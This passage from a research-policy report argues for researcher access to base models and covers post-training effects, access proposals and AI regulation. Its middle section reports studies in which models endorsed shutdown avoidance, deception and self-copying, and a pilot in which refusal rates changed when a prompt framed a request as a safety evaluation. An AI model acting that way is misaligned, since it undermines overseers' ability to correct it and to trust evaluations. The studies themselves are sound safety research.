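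Post-training also seems to make models worse at choosing randomly when asked to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose among options according to stated probabilities. On an error scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), OLMo-2 scored 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The base models were also unreliable, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

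There is much less evidence that base models are better at forecasting. *FOReCAst* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two OLMo models on questions about whether something would happen, when, and in what quantity. Instruction tuning appeared to help, but the sample was too small to be sure. Good calibration on trivia therefore doesn't establish that a base model would forecast better.

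### Do models trained only to predict behave less like agents?

Some AI safety researchers expect goal-directed systems to seek resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Base models might show less of this behaviour, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for achieving a result.

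Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested base and post-trained Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios involving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, deception and self-copying. One version of each prompt encouraged the model to keep control of what it needed for its task, and another told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. A separate model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the behaviour in question:

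| Qwen3-30B version | With the encouraging prompt | With the discouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base model showed less of the behaviour than the other models when the prompt encouraged it, and more when the prompt discouraged it. This is most likely because the base model followed both prompts less closely, so the result is weak evidence about whether it is less like an agent. The study had no neutral prompt, and it excluded nonsensical responses, which only the base models produced.

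*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked the behaviour through OLMo-3's post-training by running the same 76 scenarios on 16 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The rate was 25.0% after fine-tuning on examples, peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The two judging models agreed on only 69% of responses on average, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact rates. The study did not test the base version, even though that version is public, so it could not settle the question.

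A pilot experiment in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did include OLMo-3's base version. It tested whether models respond differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation rather than real use. The base model refused about 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described an evaluation, while the post-trained model leaned towards refusing more often. With only 20 test items, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that post-training caused the extra refusals, a possibility that researchers could not have tested with the post-trained model alone.

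It is therefore still unclear whether prediction alone produces less agent-like behaviour. A better test would put the request in a document that a base model could naturally continue, and include a neutral version.

### Are published base models good enough?

For many studies, a published base model is better than a hosted one. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three problems with closed models:

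- **Versions:** The developer may change or retire the model, as OpenAI did with Codex.
- **Credit:** A hosted product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools. Researchers can't tell how much of the result comes from the language model itself.
- **Missing information:** Most services return only text, while many tests need the probability of an answer the model did not choose.

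Michaelov and colleagues describe a test that depends on these probabilities. Someone who has forgotten their pillow on a camping trip fills an old sweater with something else. Leaves would be an unusual choice, but water would be impossible. A model that has learned this difference should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if the word it rates most likely is neither. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early rival from AI21 Labs, that gives researchers the probability of any token they choose.

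They conclude that closed models are suitable for showing that something is possible, producing solutions that anyone can check, and studying how current products affect people. They recommend that researchers use open weights where possible for reliable evaluations and comparisons, and that journal and conference reviewers be able to reject papers that use closed models without addressing these problems.

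Their argument makes a strong case for access to weights but doesn't distinguish base models from assistants. The open-weight gpt-oss meets their standard for a reliable evaluation, yet no one outside OpenAI can compare it with the version before post-training. A developer could also solve much of the credit problem while keeping the weights private, by hosting a model without added tools, as Michaelov and colleagues say OpenAI did with GPT-3.

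Published base models also trail the best closed models, by less than a year on recent estimates. In 2023, one researcher told Bucknall and Trager that GPT-4 could easily use *x* and *y* to stand for other words, but that large open models struggled. That example is probably out of date, since much stronger base models have become public, but the same problem recurs whenever a new ability first appears in a closed model.

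Training the largest models further costs even more than running them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 41 high-end Nvidia chips that together cost roughly $1 million. Researchers who only want to examine a model's internal activity can use some open models for free through publicly funded services such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric.

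Undisclosed training data can make results misleading. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some models improved on benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewarded answers at random. This should happen only if a model has already seen very similar problems, and uncertainty about whether it has complicated many early studies of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models. Zhang and colleagues removed 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their own training set but could not remove them from Alibaba's pretraining data. Their method also recovered about 87% of the gain for a Llama model on an easier test, so the pattern is not unique to Qwen.

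When pretraining data includes text written by chatbots or formatted as instructions, research on agent-like behaviour suffers most. If a base model has learned from records of AI systems using tools, researchers can't treat it as a model that only learned to predict human writing. Fully open projects such as OLMo let researchers check the training data for such text, but only for smaller models.

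Some questions cannot be answered with data and weights alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves later. Testing this directly requires pretraining models on different text, which researchers cannot do through hosted access to a finished base model.

Published base models are good substitutes for closed ones in research on how training works in general, but they cannot show where a particular closed model's behaviour came from.

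### Four ways to widen access

| Proposal | Cost to the developer | Reason for withholding that it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted researchers | Chips, vetting and monitoring | Misuse, and rivals obtaining the weights | The developer decides who can study its model |
| Long notice before retirement | Running the model for longer | Running costs, since the developer can still end the service | It only delays the loss |
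| Archived versions that the developer can restore | Storage, and keeping old software working | Low demand | Outsiders have to trust that the model has not changed |
| Publishing an old base model once stronger ones are public | Preparing the files and checking for legal problems | Misuse, competition and running costs | The developer cannot undo it, and the model may contain private or copyrighted text |

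Bucknall and Trager developed the most detailed plan for vetted access, after reviewing 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. All 19 of the papers on making models behave as users want used open models or models built by the researchers' own organisations, rather than a hosted service.

One proposal is a separate research service that would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and more information about each model. It would also offer "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of post-training. A base model and the assistant made from it would be one such family.

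Researchers who are more trusted would get more sensitive access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could judge applications, which would partly answer the objection that the company chooses its own critics. But the board would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and confidentiality could prevent researchers from publishing the details that others need to check their work.

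Bucknall and Trager leave internal activity and weights out of the basic service because both are sensitive. With enough access to internal activity, an outsider could approximately reconstruct the weights. Their plan would therefore suit calibration studies better than research on a model's inner workings. OpenAI's program for the GPT-4 base model shows that vetted access is feasible, but also that researchers need a commitment on how long access will last.

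Long notice before a model is withdrawn is easier to provide. At the earlier illustrative cost of $384 a day, another six months of access would cost about $70,000. The extra time would let researchers finish experiments and collect outputs for later comparison, but it would not help anyone who wants to repeat the work years later.

An archive of old models would help researchers. Storing a model is cheap. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up about 810 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could run an old model for a few days each year, on dates announced in advance. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights when it first releases the model, so that an auditor could later confirm that they had not changed. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.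 The promise does not include access for researchers, and it does not clearly cover base versions that Anthropic never released.

Publishing old base models would help researchers most, because it would give them permanent access to exact versions and their internals. To keep the added risk of misuse low, developers should check that models already public are stronger in dangerous areas such as biology, including after fine-tuning, and not just on general benchmarks. Code-davinci-002 is a good candidate by that standard, and it is hard to replace because OpenAI trained it before ChatGPT's release.

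A developer could test an old model for memorised private information and long copyrighted passages before publishing it, but could not be sure of finding everything. Where the risk of missing something is too high, access on the developer's servers is the better choice.

### What do current rules require?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to offer base models to the public or to independent academics, and they do not ban publishing base weights as such.

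The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act treat everything a developer does to a model from the main pretraining run onward as part of the same model's life cycle, so a base model and the assistant built from it do not automatically count as separate models. The Act exempts openly licensed models with public weights from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even exempt developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The summary requirement could discourage a company from publishing an old base model whose data it has never described.

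The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring access. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, if one exists. They also agree to protect a model's unpublished weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one the public can already download. That exemption rests on the same reasoning as the proposal to publish old base models.

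California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights, and a developer must publish a report when it makes a new model available. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as making it available, so a developer can let vetted testers evaluate a model without publishing a report. GPT-3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the threshold, so the law would not restrict its release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach, including on the security of unreleased weights.

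US federal policy has mostly encouraged open weights without requiring them. A 2024 Commerce Department report recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting their release, and the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.
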